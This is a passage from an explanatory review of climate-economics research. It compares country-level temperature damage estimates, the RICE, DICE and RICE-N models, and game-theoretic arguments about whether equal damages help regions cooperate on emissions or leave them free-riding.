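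The gains are much less certain than the losses. When Burke and colleagues allow temperature to act over five further years, cold, rich countries also lose heavily, and the projected world loss rises to 74%. In Kalkuhl and Wenz's long-run comparison, cold regions lose as much per degree as hot ones, and polar regions lose most because they warm most. Burke and colleagues also treat each country as if it warmed alone, but a cold country that sells to hot ones would share some of their losses through trade. Their figures also leave out sea-level rise, which matters for cold countries with long coasts.

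There is fairly strong evidence that warming harms hot countries, but only weak evidence that it helps cold ones. The uncertainty about cold countries matters politically because a government that expects to gain from warming has no selfish reason to pay for abatement.

### Putting the estimates into models

Gazzotti and colleagues use these country-level estimates in RICE50+ without first fitting a global curve. The model's climate component calculates a global temperature, which a statistical step calibrated on large climate models converts into regional temperatures. Each regional temperature then changes that region's growth.

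*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the equations, because its own model, JUSTICE, borrows them. With the algebra tidied up, they amount to:

> share of output left = share left one step earlier × (1 + effect of temperature on growth)

A region that has already lost 2% of its output and loses another 0.7% in the current step keeps 0.98 × 0.993, or 97.3%, of its output. JUSTICE uses the approach of Kalkuhl and Wenz, in which the growth effect depends on how much the temperature has just changed, so this share stops falling once warming stops. With the curve from Burke and colleagues, the effect depends on how hot the region is compared with its past, so the share keeps falling for as long as the heat lasts. The choice of growth effect can therefore make the damages modest or ruinous.

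The number of regions also matters. *Global sensitivity analysis of integrated assessment models with multivariate outputs* runs RICE50+ with only five regions, one of which combines the Middle East and Africa. Averaging over such large regions hides much of the variation that country-level estimates are meant to capture.

The Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE) projects population and income for 184 countries. It adds up separate losses from deaths, farming, energy use and rising seas, so it does not depend on a single regression of output on temperature. Rennels and colleagues include an approximation of GIVE among their 100 models and use the growth curve from Burke and colleagues as one of their damage functions.

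Other modellers have kept the older, milder damage function. *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* follows RICE in making damage proportional to current output, but acknowledges that, if Burke and colleagues are right, this may understate losses in the tropics and the south and overstate them in the north.

Local estimates can also change estimated global damages. Kalkuhl and Wenz combined their local estimates into a global damage curve and put it into the 2016 version of DICE. The social cost of carbon for 2020 rose from $37 a tonne to between $132 and $142 with the estimate from yearly changes, and to $73 with the long-run comparison. Both estimates leave out sea-level rise, extreme weather and harm that markets do not price.

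### Does a hot year predict a hotter climate?

All the panel estimates use temperatures in particular years, whereas climate change is a lasting shift in normal conditions. A farmer cannot switch crops for one hot summer but can over twenty years, and a city can gradually rebuild for heat. If people adapt like this, estimates from yearly data overstate the damage. They could also understate it. Dell and colleagues note that lasting warming may affect water tables, soil and health in ways that a single hot year does not.

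Projections of losses from 3 or 4 °C of warming also rely on the shape of a curve well beyond most of the temperature variation used to estimate it. In the data behind the estimate, a country's temperature was more than 1 °C away from its own average in only about 6% of years.

The evidence on this objection is not decisive. Dell and colleagues tested whether the countries that warmed most over ten to fifteen years also had the largest slowdowns in economic growth. In poor countries, they found effects similar to those of yearly temperature changes, but the estimates were less precise. Burke and colleagues fitted their curve separately to 1960–1989 and 1990–2010 and got nearly identical results. This suggests that people had not become less sensitive to hot years, but it still tests only their response to weather.

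Kalkuhl and Wenz offer the most direct comparison, because they apply several methods to the same regions. When they related changes in average output between decades to changes in average temperature, they found no significant effect. They suspect the temperature changes were too small for an effect to show, since regions had warmed by only 0.46 °C on average even over their longer interval. They also compared warmer and cooler regions within countries, which have had generations to adjust. For 2099, with very high emissions, this comparison implies a loss of 7.4% of world output, while their yearly estimate implies 13.4%.

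That gap is about what one would expect if adaptation offset nearly half of the harm, and Kalkuhl and Wenz cite earlier work by Dell and colleagues suggesting that it offsets half. The gap does not prove that adaptation is the cause, because warm and cool regions of one country can differ in other ways. The result also depends on controlling for altitude, since mountain regions are both colder and harder to reach.

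*Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (2021) calls for more work on regional damage functions because global productivity reveals little about any one country. But it warns that rainfall and extreme events could matter more to a region than its yearly mean temperature, so average temperature may not be the best measure of a changing climate.

The choice between the yearly and long-run estimates affects both the size of the losses and which regions lose most. In the yearly estimates, hot regions lose most because each degree does more harm there. In the long-run comparison, a degree of local warming causes the same percentage loss in every region, and losses differ only because some places warm faster than others. A model based on the long-run comparison would still have regional damages, but the largest percentage losses would be in the far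 north instead of the tropics.

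## The case that equal damages encourage regions to cooperate

Governments want different amounts of abatement when their regions lose different shares of output to climate change, and uniform damages remove that source of disagreement. Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux (2023), in *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation Through AI*, give this as one of two reasons why RICE-N "naturally encourages cooperation". They mean it as a criticism, because they think real regions have more selfish options than the simulated ones.

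### How RICE-N works

RICE-N divides the world into up to 27 fictitious regions and simulates a century in five-year steps. The regions start out very different. In the settings that Marjou and colleagues list, region 5 has almost twenty times as many people as region 4, and region 3 emits about five times as much carbon per unit of output as region 10.

In each step, a region chooses what share of its output to save, what fraction of its emissions to cut, how much to import and export, and what tariffs to charge. The richer a region's people are, the less an extra unit of consumption adds to its reward. A single neural network decides for all the regions, but it receives different information for each one.

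*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the two sets of negotiating rules that Zhang and colleagues compare in the 2025 version of their work. Under *Bilateral Negotiation*, each region tells every other region what mitigation rate it promises and what rate it wants in return. It must meet the highest rate it has agreed to in any deal. Under *Basic Club*, regions propose a rate for a club, and those that accept share a common minimum. Outsiders face a tariff that grows with the gap between their rate and the club's.

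In the paper that introduced RICE-N, the damage equation is:

> share of output left = 1 − a₁ × T − a₂ × T²

T is the rise in global mean temperature, and neither a₁ nor a₂ has a regional index. The same paper, however, includes "damage function" in a list of inputs specific to each agent, which suggests that damages could differ. Marjou and colleagues print another equation, which matches the published code in Salesforce and Mila's *rice_helpers.py* (2022):

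> share of output left = 1 / (1 + a₁ × T + a₂ × T^a₃)

The two forms give nearly the same result when losses are small. If the terms in a₁ and a₂ add up to 3%, the first leaves 97.0% of output and the second 97.1%. If they add up to 50%, the first leaves half of output and the second leaves two-thirds. The second form, which the code uses, gives smaller losses at high warming and can never reduce output to zero.

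In its default form, RICE-N almost certainly takes the same percentage of output from every region. In the code, the function that calculates damages uses the temperature and the three coefficients, but not the region. Another part of the program lets some constants vary between regions, but the eight regional settings that Marjou and colleagues list cover technology, capital, population and carbon intensity, not damage.

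### The claim and the two remedies

Marjou and colleagues of the French telecoms company Orange came to RICE-N after studying whether rival mobile operators would cooperate to save energy at quiet times. They think RICE-N encourages cooperation because "every country suffers the same penalties from the damage function" and because no country has a more self-serving way to limit climate damage than cutting carbon.

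The code supports the point about greed, because the only variable in the damage function is global temperature, which depends on everyone's emissions. A region can get richer by saving more, and it may improve its terms of trade with tariffs, but warming still reduces its output by the same percentage.

Marjou and colleagues propose two changes to make the model more realistic. They would give each region its own damage function, since regions differ in how they respond to global and local temperatures. They would also let regions make "resiliency investments", whose only effect would be to reduce climate damage to the investing region's economy.

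Another critique of RICE-N, *Dynamic Grouping for Climate Change Negotiation* (2023), supports the first change. It argues that the model misrepresents what each country has at stake in the talks because it leaves out differences such as rising seas around tropical islands and thawing permafrost in cold regions. This is a good reason to think regional damages are more realistic, but it does not show that they would make regions cooperate less.

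The experiments by Marjou and colleagues don't test the effect of equal damages either, because they varied the regions' population and technology settings by up to 10% but didn't change the damage function. Their claim about cooperation appears in the discussion of their results, and they conclude that they have yet to identify why agents accept lower economic rewards when they negotiate. The claim is best read as a hypothesis about incentives. They give it only one sentence, but a fuller argument is possible.

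### Why equal losses make a bargain easier

If warming reduces every region's output by the same percentage, no region gains from it. Leaving aside the cost of abatement, every region then prefers less warming to more, so no government has a reason to delay climate negotiations in order to get a warmer world.

Regions may even agree on how much to abate under a treaty that requires all of them to cut emissions by the same fraction. If damage and abatement each take the same percentage of output everywhere, every region keeps the same share of its gross output, and the same mitigation rate maximises that share. Small and large regions would therefore prefer the same rate, provided they also have the same growth and discount rates.

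This unanimity disappears when damages differ by region. With the RICE coefficients that Estrada and colleagues list, a little more warming at 2 °C costs India about 2.4 times as large a share of its output as it costs Russia. India would therefore want a higher common rate than Russia would, even if abatement were equally expensive in both.

A small example shows how much regions could gain from a bargain. Take four identical regions. Each receives a benefit of 1 for every unit of abatement, whoever carries it out, and pays half the square of its own abatement:

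> payoff = total abatement of all four − ½ × (own abatement)²

A region's marginal cost of abatement rises in proportion to the amount it already abates. At 1 unit, the marginal cost is 1 per unit, which equals the region's own benefit from abating more, so a self-interested region stops there. Total abatement is 4, and each region pays 0.5 and ends up with a net benefit of 3.5.

Under full cooperation, the regions count the benefit to all four, which is 4 per unit, so each continues until it has abated 4 units. Total abatement is 16, each region pays 8, and each ends up with 8. Here are the payoffs when all four do the same amount:

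| Abatement by each region | Benefit to each | Cost to each | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (self-interested outcome) | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 (full cooperation) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

All four regions prefer the same row, so they have no reason to argue about the target. An agreement is worthwhile even if they don't find the best row, because moving from 1 unit to 2 captures more than half of the available gain.

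Equal effort is an obvious way to divide the work, and in this example it is also the cheapest. If one region abated 7 units and the others 3 each, the total would still be 16, but the combined cost would rise from 32 to 38, because each extra unit a region abates costs more than the one before. A negotiator's proposal that every region abate the same amount would therefore be both fair and efficient.

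Each region gains 4.5 from the agreement, so none needs compensation either. A region indifferent to warming that joined on the same terms would pay 8 and get nothing, so the others would have to offer it at least 8 to sign. Such transfers are hard to negotiate, and uniform damages can make them unnecessary.

The gains from cooperation grow with the number of regions. With N regions of this kind, each region's payoff is (N − 1)²/2 higher under full cooperation than when every region acts in its own interest. For 27 regions, this is a gain of 338 over a self-interested payoff of 26.5.

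Self-interest can also lead regions to abate more if they negotiate a single abatement level that binds them all. A self-interested region choosing only its own abatement would choose 1 unit. If it were choosing one level for all four regions, it would choose 4 units each, because every unit it takes on now brings three more from the others. Under uniform damages and equal costs, every region would choose the same level. The common minimum rate in the Basic Club resembles such a binding level, although a region can refuse to join the club.

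### Where equal damages are not enough

The example assumes that a unit of abatement is worth the same amount of money to every region. Uniform damages guarantee this only if the economies are the same size. When sizes differ, regions may still agree on a common rate, but a small region may be tempted to leave abatement to the large ones, which have more reason to act even if the talks fail.

The assumption of equal costs matters more for the bargain, and RICE-N does not satisfy it. In the code published by Salesforce and Mila, the cost of a given mitigation rate, as a share of output, is proportional to the region's carbon intensity. At the start of a run, region 3 would give up about five times as large a share of its output as region 10 to cut its emissions by the same fraction. Region 3 would avoid more carbon per dollar of output, but all regions would share the benefit.

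Suppose damages stay equal but abatement costs twice as much in one of the four regions. If each region acts selfishly, the high-cost region abates half a unit and gets a net benefit of 3.25, while the other three get 3 each. If all four abate 4 units each, the other three get 8 each, but the high-cost region pays 16 for a benefit of 16. Its net benefit falls to zero, so it would refuse to sign.

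All four regions could still gain. The plan with the largest total payoff has the high-cost region abate 2 units and the others 4 each, for payoffs of 10 to the high-cost region and 6 to each of the others. But there is no longer an obvious bargain. The high-cost region wants to abate half as much as the others, who may resent that it gains most or suspect it of exaggerating its costs. Regions that agree completely about the harm from warming can still disagree about how much each should abate.

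### What changes when regions can protect themselves

The proposal for resilience investment suggests another reason why cooperation may come too easily in RICE-N. A region that cuts emissions shares the benefit with the whole world, but it keeps nearly all the benefit of building a sea wall or breeding heat-tolerant crops. Marjou and colleagues describe resilience as a less efficient, selfish option that requires no trust, and suggest that it could protect regions against badly designed negotiating rules.

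If each region in the four-region example has already paid for protection that halves its losses from warming, a unit of abatement is worth 0.5 to each region instead of 1. Self-interested abatement falls from 1 unit to 0.5, and cooperative abatement from 4 units to 2. The gain from cooperating falls from 4.5 per region to about 1.1, a quarter of what it was, because the agreement adds half as much abatement and each unit is worth half as much.

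Regions with good protection therefore have less to lose if the talks fail. When the gain from an agreement is this small, the cost of negotiating and policing it could easily use up the gain. Marjou and colleagues seem right that leaving resilience out of the model makes agreement more attractive.

Leaving resilience out also raises the amount that regions abate without cooperating. In the example, each self-interested region abates 1 unit when it cannot protect itself and 0.5 when it can. A modeller who added resilience to RICE-N and saw mitigation rates fall could mistake this change in self-interest for a breakdown of cooperation. Resilience does not change the ratio of cooperative to selfish abatement, which is four to one in both cases.

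The two proposed changes also overlap. If regions could buy protection, rich ones would probably buy more, so losses at a given temperature would differ between regions even if they all started with the same damage curve.

### Gaining from an agreement and keeping to it

Saying that a model "encourages cooperation" can mean either that every region would be better off with an agreement or that every region would keep to one. Uniform damages support the first claim well, at least when regions' costs are similar. They remove disputes over whether warming is bad, how much to abate and whom to compensate, any of which could stop governments from signing.

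The second statement does not follow. The four-region example compares everyone abating 4 units with everyone abating 1. A government that has signed can also compare abating 4 units with abating fewer while the other three keep their promises. It pays the whole cost of its last unit and receives a quarter of the benefit, so it gains by abating less. Equal damages give every region that same quarter without making it any larger.

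## The case that regions free-ride even when damages are equal

In the four-region example, a region gains by breaking the agreement. Under full cooperation, each region abates 4 units and receives a payoff of 8. If one region goes back to 1 unit, the amount it would choose if nobody cooperated, while the other three still abate 4, total abatement falls from 16 to 13. The defector's abatement cost drops from 8 to 0.5, and its payoff rises to 12.5. The other three still have costs of 8 each, so their payoffs fall to 5.

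Economists who doubt that uniform damages produce cooperation start from this calculation. They can accept that equal losses help governments agree on a target, but they argue that each government still does better by leaving emissions cuts to the others, even if all the regions are identical.

### What a defector gains

A region does better by abating 1 unit even if it expects the others to do the same. These are its payoffs:

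| The region's own abatement | If the other three abate 4 each | If the other three abate 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | −1 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

The benefit a region gets from the others' abatement does not depend on how much it abates itself, so abating 1 unit is its best choice whatever they do. This is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player has one choice that is best whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all chosen differently.

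The gap between self-interested and cooperative abatement grows with the number of regions. Among n identical regions, a unit of abatement benefits the group n times as much as it benefits the region that pays for it. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a formula for how much each country abates. If each country gets a benefit ω from every unit of abatement, and its marginal cost rises by c with each unit it abates, it abates ω/c on its own and nω/c under full cooperation.

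A larger group has more to gain from an agreement, but its members are also more tempted to break it. A region that defects from full cooperation gains as much again as it had gained by cooperating, which is another 338 in a group of 27. A single defection also costs each of the other regions proportionally less in a larger group. Each loses 3 out of 8 in a group of four, but 26 out of 364.5, or 7%, in a group of 27.

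### Each region counts its share of world output

Real regions differ in size. Nordhaus works out what uniform damages imply in that case, assuming that every country loses the same fraction of its output and has the same carbon intensity. A self-interested country then sets this carbon price:

> carbon price = its share of world output × social cost of carbon

If the social cost of carbon is $200 a tonne, one of 27 equal regions counts about $7 of it when deciding how much to emit. A region with a quarter of world output counts $50, so it still ignores three-quarters of the harm.

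The effect on emissions depends on how abatement costs rise with the size of the cut. If costs rise with the square of the fraction of emissions cut, as Nordhaus assumes, a region that counts 4% of the harm makes 4% of the cooperative cut. DICE uses a power of 2.6, which makes the first cuts cheaper. The small region then makes about 13% of the cooperative cut, and the large one about 42%.

Unequal sizes raise the average carbon price because large economies take more of the harm into account. Suppose one region produces 25% of world output and 25 others produce 3% each. If the large region sets a price of $50 and the small ones $6, the output-weighted average is $17. With 27 equal regions, it would be about $7. Using countries' actual GDPs, Nordhaus calculates that the average self-interested price is about 12% of the cooperative one. The 2010 version of RICE, in which damages differ by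 region, gives 11%. The comparison is rough because the two calculations divide up the world differently, but it doesn't suggest that equal damages bring self-interested policy much closer to cooperation.

### Why stable coalitions are small

If one region refuses to sign an agreement, the others can still cooperate. Economists usually assume that the members of such a coalition maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. In the example, each member of a coalition of m regions abates m units because it counts the benefit to all m members, while each outsider abates 1 unit.

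| Members | Total abatement | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | – |

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The coalition of four is unstable because a region that leaves gets 9.5 instead of 8. A coalition of three is just stable, because a member gets 5.5 whether it stays or leaves, and the outsider would lose by joining. A region gets less by openly staying out than the 12.5 it got by signing and then cheating, because the other three abate only 3 units each instead of 4 when they know the fourth is not taking part.

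The same limit applies however many regions there are. A region that leaves a coalition of m members reduces its abatement from m units to 1, which saves it (m² − 1)/2. Each remaining member also does one unit less, so total abatement falls by 2(m − 1). The saving exceeds the loss if

> (m² − 1)/2 > 2(m − 1), or m > 3

This condition does not depend on the number of regions outside the coalition. Among 27 regions, a coalition of three raises total abatement from 27 units to 33, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 729.

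Barrett derives the same result in the FAO report and illustrates it with ten countries. A coalition of three raises the ten countries' combined net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the coalition captures about 12% of the possible gain. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, points out that the coalition size of three does not depend on the damage from emissions or the cost of abatement, because each changes the costs and benefits of membership in the same proportion.

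The number also depends on assuming that all countries are identical, that benefits rise linearly with abatement and costs with its square, that there is only one agreement, and that a country that leaves expects all the others to stay. With other benefit and cost curves, Barrett finds stable coalitions that range from no countries to all of them, but large coalitions form only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries acting in their own interest. Barrett's earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), used two different models and concluded from both that agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

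Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, also required a coalition to be profitable for its members and safe from free-riding. They found that such coalitions exist but usually include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Payments between countries could enlarge these coalitions, even to include every country, but only if some countries committed to cooperating.

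Coalitions can be larger if governments think further ahead. Harstad describes a version in which countries can leave but not rejoin, and each considers who would leave after it. A coalition of five is then stable. If one member left, another would follow because a coalition of four is unstable. The first would end up outside a coalition of three, which is worse for it than staying in the coalition of five.

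A long list of signatories is weak evidence of cooperation. Real treaties have far more than three members, and nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement. The usual explanation is that many countries can sign a treaty if it requires little more than they would have done anyway, as Barrett's models predict. The Kyoto Protocol required more, and Harstad notes that only 37 countries committed to cuts under it and that Canada withdrew in 2011 when it found compliance costly.

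### Nordhaus and Yang's estimates

*A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) presented the RICE model and used it to quantify the gap between self-interested and cooperative climate policy. Nordhaus and Yang described RICE as the first empirical application of noncooperative game theory to global environmental policy.

Nordhaus and Yang divided the world into ten regions. The United States, Japan, China, the European Union and the former Soviet Union each acted as one decision-maker. The other five regions were India, Brazil with Indonesia, and three groups of progressively smaller countries, with 11, 38 and 137 members. A single government acting for all 137 of the smallest countries would have far more reason to abate than any of them has alone, so they divided each group's benefit by the number of countries in it.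 A government in the group of 38, for example, counted only 1/38 of what the group gained. In some runs, they combined the last five regions into a "rest of the world".

In Nordhaus and Yang's model, damage depended on global mean temperature, but the damage coefficients differed by region. Few reliable studies covered developing countries, so Nordhaus and Yang assumed that warming harms a given industry equally everywhere. They applied American estimates to each region's mix of farming, coastal activity and other sectors. At 2.5 °C of warming, losses ranged from 0.9% of output in the former Soviet Union to 2.1% in the rest-of-the-world region. They called this distribution highly conjectural.

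They then compared a world without climate policy with the self-interested outcome and with full cooperation:

| | No policy | Self-interest | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions in 2000 | 0 | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Average tax per tonne of carbon in 2000 | 0 | $0.24 | $6.19 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.06 °C | 2.97 °C | 2.84 °C |
| Gain over no policy (present value) | 0 | $43 billion | $344 billion |

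The cooperative tax is equivalent to about $1.70 per tonne of carbon dioxide, far below recent estimates of the social cost of carbon, and it prevents only 0.22 °C of warming by 2100. The ratios between the self-interested and cooperative results are more useful than these absolute levels. Self-interested governments set an average tax about 4% as high as the cooperative one and obtained an eighth of the possible gain.

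The largest economies set the highest taxes when acting in their own interest. The European Union's tax was $0.86 and the United States' was $0.65, compared with $0.10 in India and $0.01 in the smallest countries. The European Union produced about a third of world output in 1990, but its tax was only 14% of the cooperative level, probably because much of the harm from a tonne of emissions comes decades later, when Europe's share of the world economy is smaller. Nordhaus and Yang expected the gap between self-interest and cooperation to widen as national economies became more equal in size.

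The gains from cooperation were very uneven. These are the gains over no policy, in billions of 1990 dollars:

| Region | Loss of output at 2.5 °C | Gain under self-interest | Gain under full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.1% | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Japan | 1.2% | 3.6 | 46.3 |
| China | 1.5% | 8.7 | 39.4 |
| European Union | 1.2% | 7.9 | 28.5 |
| Former Soviet Union | 0.9% | 2.7 | 4.1 |
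| Rest of the world | 2.1% | 16.5 | 224.8 |

The United States is $2.1 billion worse off under cooperation than in the self-interested outcome. It has large emissions to cut early, while its share of the world economy, and so of the benefit, is shrinking. Nordhaus and Yang warn in their abstract that high-income countries may be the major losers from cooperation, but their figures support this only for the United States. Japan and the European Union gain a good deal.

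Differences in climate damage cannot explain much of this pattern, because the three rich regions lose almost the same share of output at 2.5 °C. Nordhaus and Yang attribute the pattern mainly to initial emissions and economic growth. Even so, the United States loses so little from an agreement that giving every region the world's average damage coefficient might turn that loss into a gain. The United States would then have a reason to prefer an agreement to none, but it would still have a reason to let others cut emissions, because most of the benefit of its own cuts would go abroad.

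Even if damages were equal, regions would still pay for abatement before benefiting from it. Up to 2050, the cooperative policy leaves every region except Japan with less cumulative consumption than no policy would. The "rest of the world" region gains the most in the long run, but by 2050 it is almost $100 billion behind.

Chen and Shi later used RICE to model governments that plan only a limited time ahead and assume that the others will not change their behaviour. In most periods, these governments cut emissions even less than in the self-interested outcome.

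### What could hold an agreement together

Regions can avoid free-riding because their governments meet repeatedly and can respond to what others do. Suppose the four regions face the same choice every round. Each abates 4 units until someone defects, then abates 1 unit in every later round. A defector gets 12.5 instead of 8 in the round it defects, a gain of 4.5, but gets 3.5 instead of 8 in every later round, a loss of 4.5. A region does better by cooperating if it values a payoff in the next round more than half as much as one now.

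Barrett shows in the FAO report that this threshold of one half applies to any number of identical countries. If a round lasts five years, as in RICE-N, governments meet the threshold if they discount the future by less than about 15% a year. Less patient governments can sustain a weaker agreement. By Harstad's formula, four regions that value the next round a quarter as much as the current one could hold each other to 2.5 units.

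Equal damages make this threat more effective because they give every region of the same size the same reason to fear a collapse, while a region indifferent to warming would have none. But damages are just as equal in a one-round game, and every region then abates 1 unit, because cooperation is possible only when other regions can retaliate.

The threat is weak, however, because all four regions get 3.5 a round if they carry it out and 8 if they forgive the defector and start again. A government that expects forgiveness has little to fear from defecting. Barrett therefore calculates how many countries could sustain full cooperation if they had no reason to renegotiate the punishment. In one set of examples, which uses different benefit and cost curves, the limit is 102 countries when the gain from cooperating is small and 67 when it is a little more than twice as large. Even with repetition,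 the regions might not cooperate, because if they all abated 1 unit in every round, none would gain by changing course alone.

A treaty can also include a minimum-participation rule. If the treaty takes effect only when all four regions sign, a region that refuses gets 3.5 instead of the 9.5 it would get outside a coalition of three, so it prefers to sign and get 8. This works if the other three would abandon the treaty, but they would be tempted to go ahead without the fourth region and get 5.5 each. The rule also doesn't stop a region from signing and then cheating.

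Harstad describes another way to discourage free-riding. In this model, identical countries invest in clean technology and choose how long their treaty will last. If one country stays out, the others may sign only a short treaty, hoping it will join the next one. Countries invest less before new talks because those with more clean technology tend to receive tougher targets. Staying out therefore slows investment by the others, which harms the outsider too. As a result, coalitions can grow well beyond three members.

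Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and penalise countries that do not join with a uniform tariff on all imports from them. He tested this in a model with 15 regions that differ in abatement costs and trade but have uniform damages, meaning that each region's domestic cost of carbon is proportional to its GDP.

Without a tariff, no region joined Nordhaus's climate club at any of the four carbon prices he tried, which ranged from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. At a price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve the full gain from cooperation. Damages were the same with and without the tariff, so the tariff must explain the difference. Nordhaus also tried other estimates of how damages are divided among regions, and they had almost no effect on participation.

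His figures for the United States show why. Suppose the carbon price is $25 and all other high-income countries have joined. If the United States stays out, it spends $0.3 billion a year on abatement and avoids $7.3 billion of damage, mostly because of other countries' abatement. If it joins, it spends $11.9 billion and avoids $10.7 billion of damage, so it is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4% tariff, staying out costs it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining brings in $36.7 billion from tariffs on the remaining outsiders, so it is $44.1 billion better off if it joins.

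This threat is more credible than a return to low abatement, because small tariffs benefit the countries that charge them. But Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments rewrite trade law to allow the tariffs. He also warns of the danger to the world trading system. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate.

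The club also works less well at high carbon prices. Joining costs more as the price rises, but the tariff costs outsiders the same. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. With a social cost of carbon of $200, a country with a tenth of world output would have to raise its carbon price from $20 to $200 to cooperate fully, and modest tariffs would probably not be enough to make it do so.

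## Does global or local temperature drive economic losses, and how does that change national self-interest?

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) study how economies respond to global mean temperature instead of each country's own, and argue that the social cost of carbon is about $1,200 a tonne. A higher social cost raises the carbon price that a self-interested country would set for itself. At $1,200, a country with a tenth of world output would choose a price of $120 without any treaty or tariff, compared with $20 if the social cost were $200.

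DICE uses global mean temperature because it is convenient and roughly adequate. Bilal and Känzig go further, claiming that global temperature captures harm that local temperatures miss.

### What year effects leave out

If the world is 0.2 °C warmer than expected one year and growth falls by one percentage point everywhere, the year fixed effect in a country panel absorbs the entire decline, so the estimated effect of temperature includes none of it.

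This omission matters if warming does much of its harm through things that countries share, such as oceans and grain markets. A warm ocean can bring drought or storms to a country whose own temperature was normal that year, and a failed harvest abroad can raise the price of grain at home.

Bilal and Känzig estimate nearly the same small effect of local temperature when they leave out year effects, so year effects are not the whole explanation. Local and global temperatures often depart from their trends in different directions, which makes a country's temperature a poor indicator of how unusual the year was globally.

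### How Bilal and Känzig estimate the loss

Their January 2026 revision uses two datasets. One covers 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, and the other covers only 43 countries but goes back to 1860. Temperature and GDP both rose over these periods, so a simple comparison would link them even if neither affected the other. Bilal and Känzig therefore look only at departures from the temperature trend:

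> temperature shock = this year's global temperature − the temperature predicted from readings at least two years old

Most of these shocks are natural. El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, raises the global temperature for a year or so, and volcanic eruptions lower it. Typical shocks are 0.1 to 0.2 °C, and the largest are about 0.3 °C.

They then estimate how far GDP per person has moved from where it would otherwise have been in each of the ten years after a shock, controlling for recessions, oil prices and interest rates. A shock scaled up to 1 °C lowers GDP in the larger group of countries by 14% after six years (95% confidence interval: 6% to 22%). In the longer dataset, the loss peaks at 18% after five years. Real shocks are much smaller than 1 °C, so the loss in the data is more like 1.5% to 3% of GDP.

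Unlike climate change, a temperature shock also fades. About half of the extra warmth remains after several years, so Bilal and Känzig add up the lost output over the decade and divide it by the accumulated warmth. For example, with invented figures of five degree-years of warmth and lost output equal to 110% of one year's GDP, a permanent 1°C rise would reduce GDP by 22%. Their actual estimates are 22% in the larger group of countries and 34% in the longer dataset.

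Finally, they put the damage into a growth model like the one inside DICE. They assume that a passing shock has no permanent effect on output, which rules out the ever-growing losses that make some projections from Burke and colleagues so large. Even so, if the world warms by another 2 °C between 2024 and 2100, output in 2100 is 53% lower than it would have been without that warming. Here is how the results compare when they apply the same method to local temperature:

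| | Global temperature | Local temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect of a 1 °C shock on GDP | −14% | −1% |
| Effect of a permanent 1 °C rise on GDP | −22% | −3% |
| Welfare loss from another 2 °C by 2100 | 35% | 5% |
| Social cost of carbon per tonne | $1,207 | $149 |

None of the local estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the global social cost runs from $399 to $2,015, so even its lower end is more than twice the local figure.

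Why would the global mean matter so much more? Bilal and Känzig's answer is extreme weather. They count the days on which each country's heat, dryness, rain or wind passes a fixed threshold, and estimate separately what such days do to GDP:

| Type of extreme | Change after a 1 °C global shock | Largest GDP loss from that change |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | fivefold increase | 2% |
| Drought | 15% increase | 1.5% |
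| Heavy rain | over 50% increase | 0.5% |
| Strong wind | nearly 40% increase | 0.4% |

Local temperature shocks raise the number of hot and dry days much less than global shocks do, and they have no significant effect on rain or wind. Together, the effects of the four extremes and local temperature over time explain a little over half of the loss from global temperature. The rest could come from harm that these measures miss, or the original estimate could be too high.

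### Bad weather everywhere at once

*Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming* (Neal, Newell and Pitman, 2025) adds temperature and rainfall, averaged across all countries, to three existing models of growth. The first is the curve from Burke and colleagues. In the second, named after Matthew Kahn, only departures from a country's recent climate affect growth, so people eventually adapt to any amount of warming. The third, from Maximilian Kotz and colleagues, lets changes in temperature affect growth for several years.

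They then projected losses in 2100 under very high emissions, compared with a future of low emissions:

| Model | World loss, own weather only | World loss, with worldwide weather | Range across countries, own weather only | Range across countries, with worldwide weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke | 28% | 86% | 82% loss to 139% gain | 43% to 97% loss |
| Kahn | 4% | 19% | 2% to 7% loss | 17% to 20% loss |
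| Kotz | 11% | 40% | 21% loss to 3% gain | 11% to 56% loss |

Neal and colleagues fitted a new damage curve to the larger losses and used it in DICE-2023, which lowered the model's optimal warming from 2.7 °C to 1.7 °C.

No country in the table gains from warming once worldwide weather is included. This would matter for negotiations because it would give Russia and other cold countries a self-interested reason to cut emissions. But the result partly follows from the equations, which give every country the same response to worldwide weather, so a large enough global effect is bound to turn every gain into a loss. Neal and colleagues report signs that hot countries respond more strongly, and suggest letting the response vary between countries as the next step.

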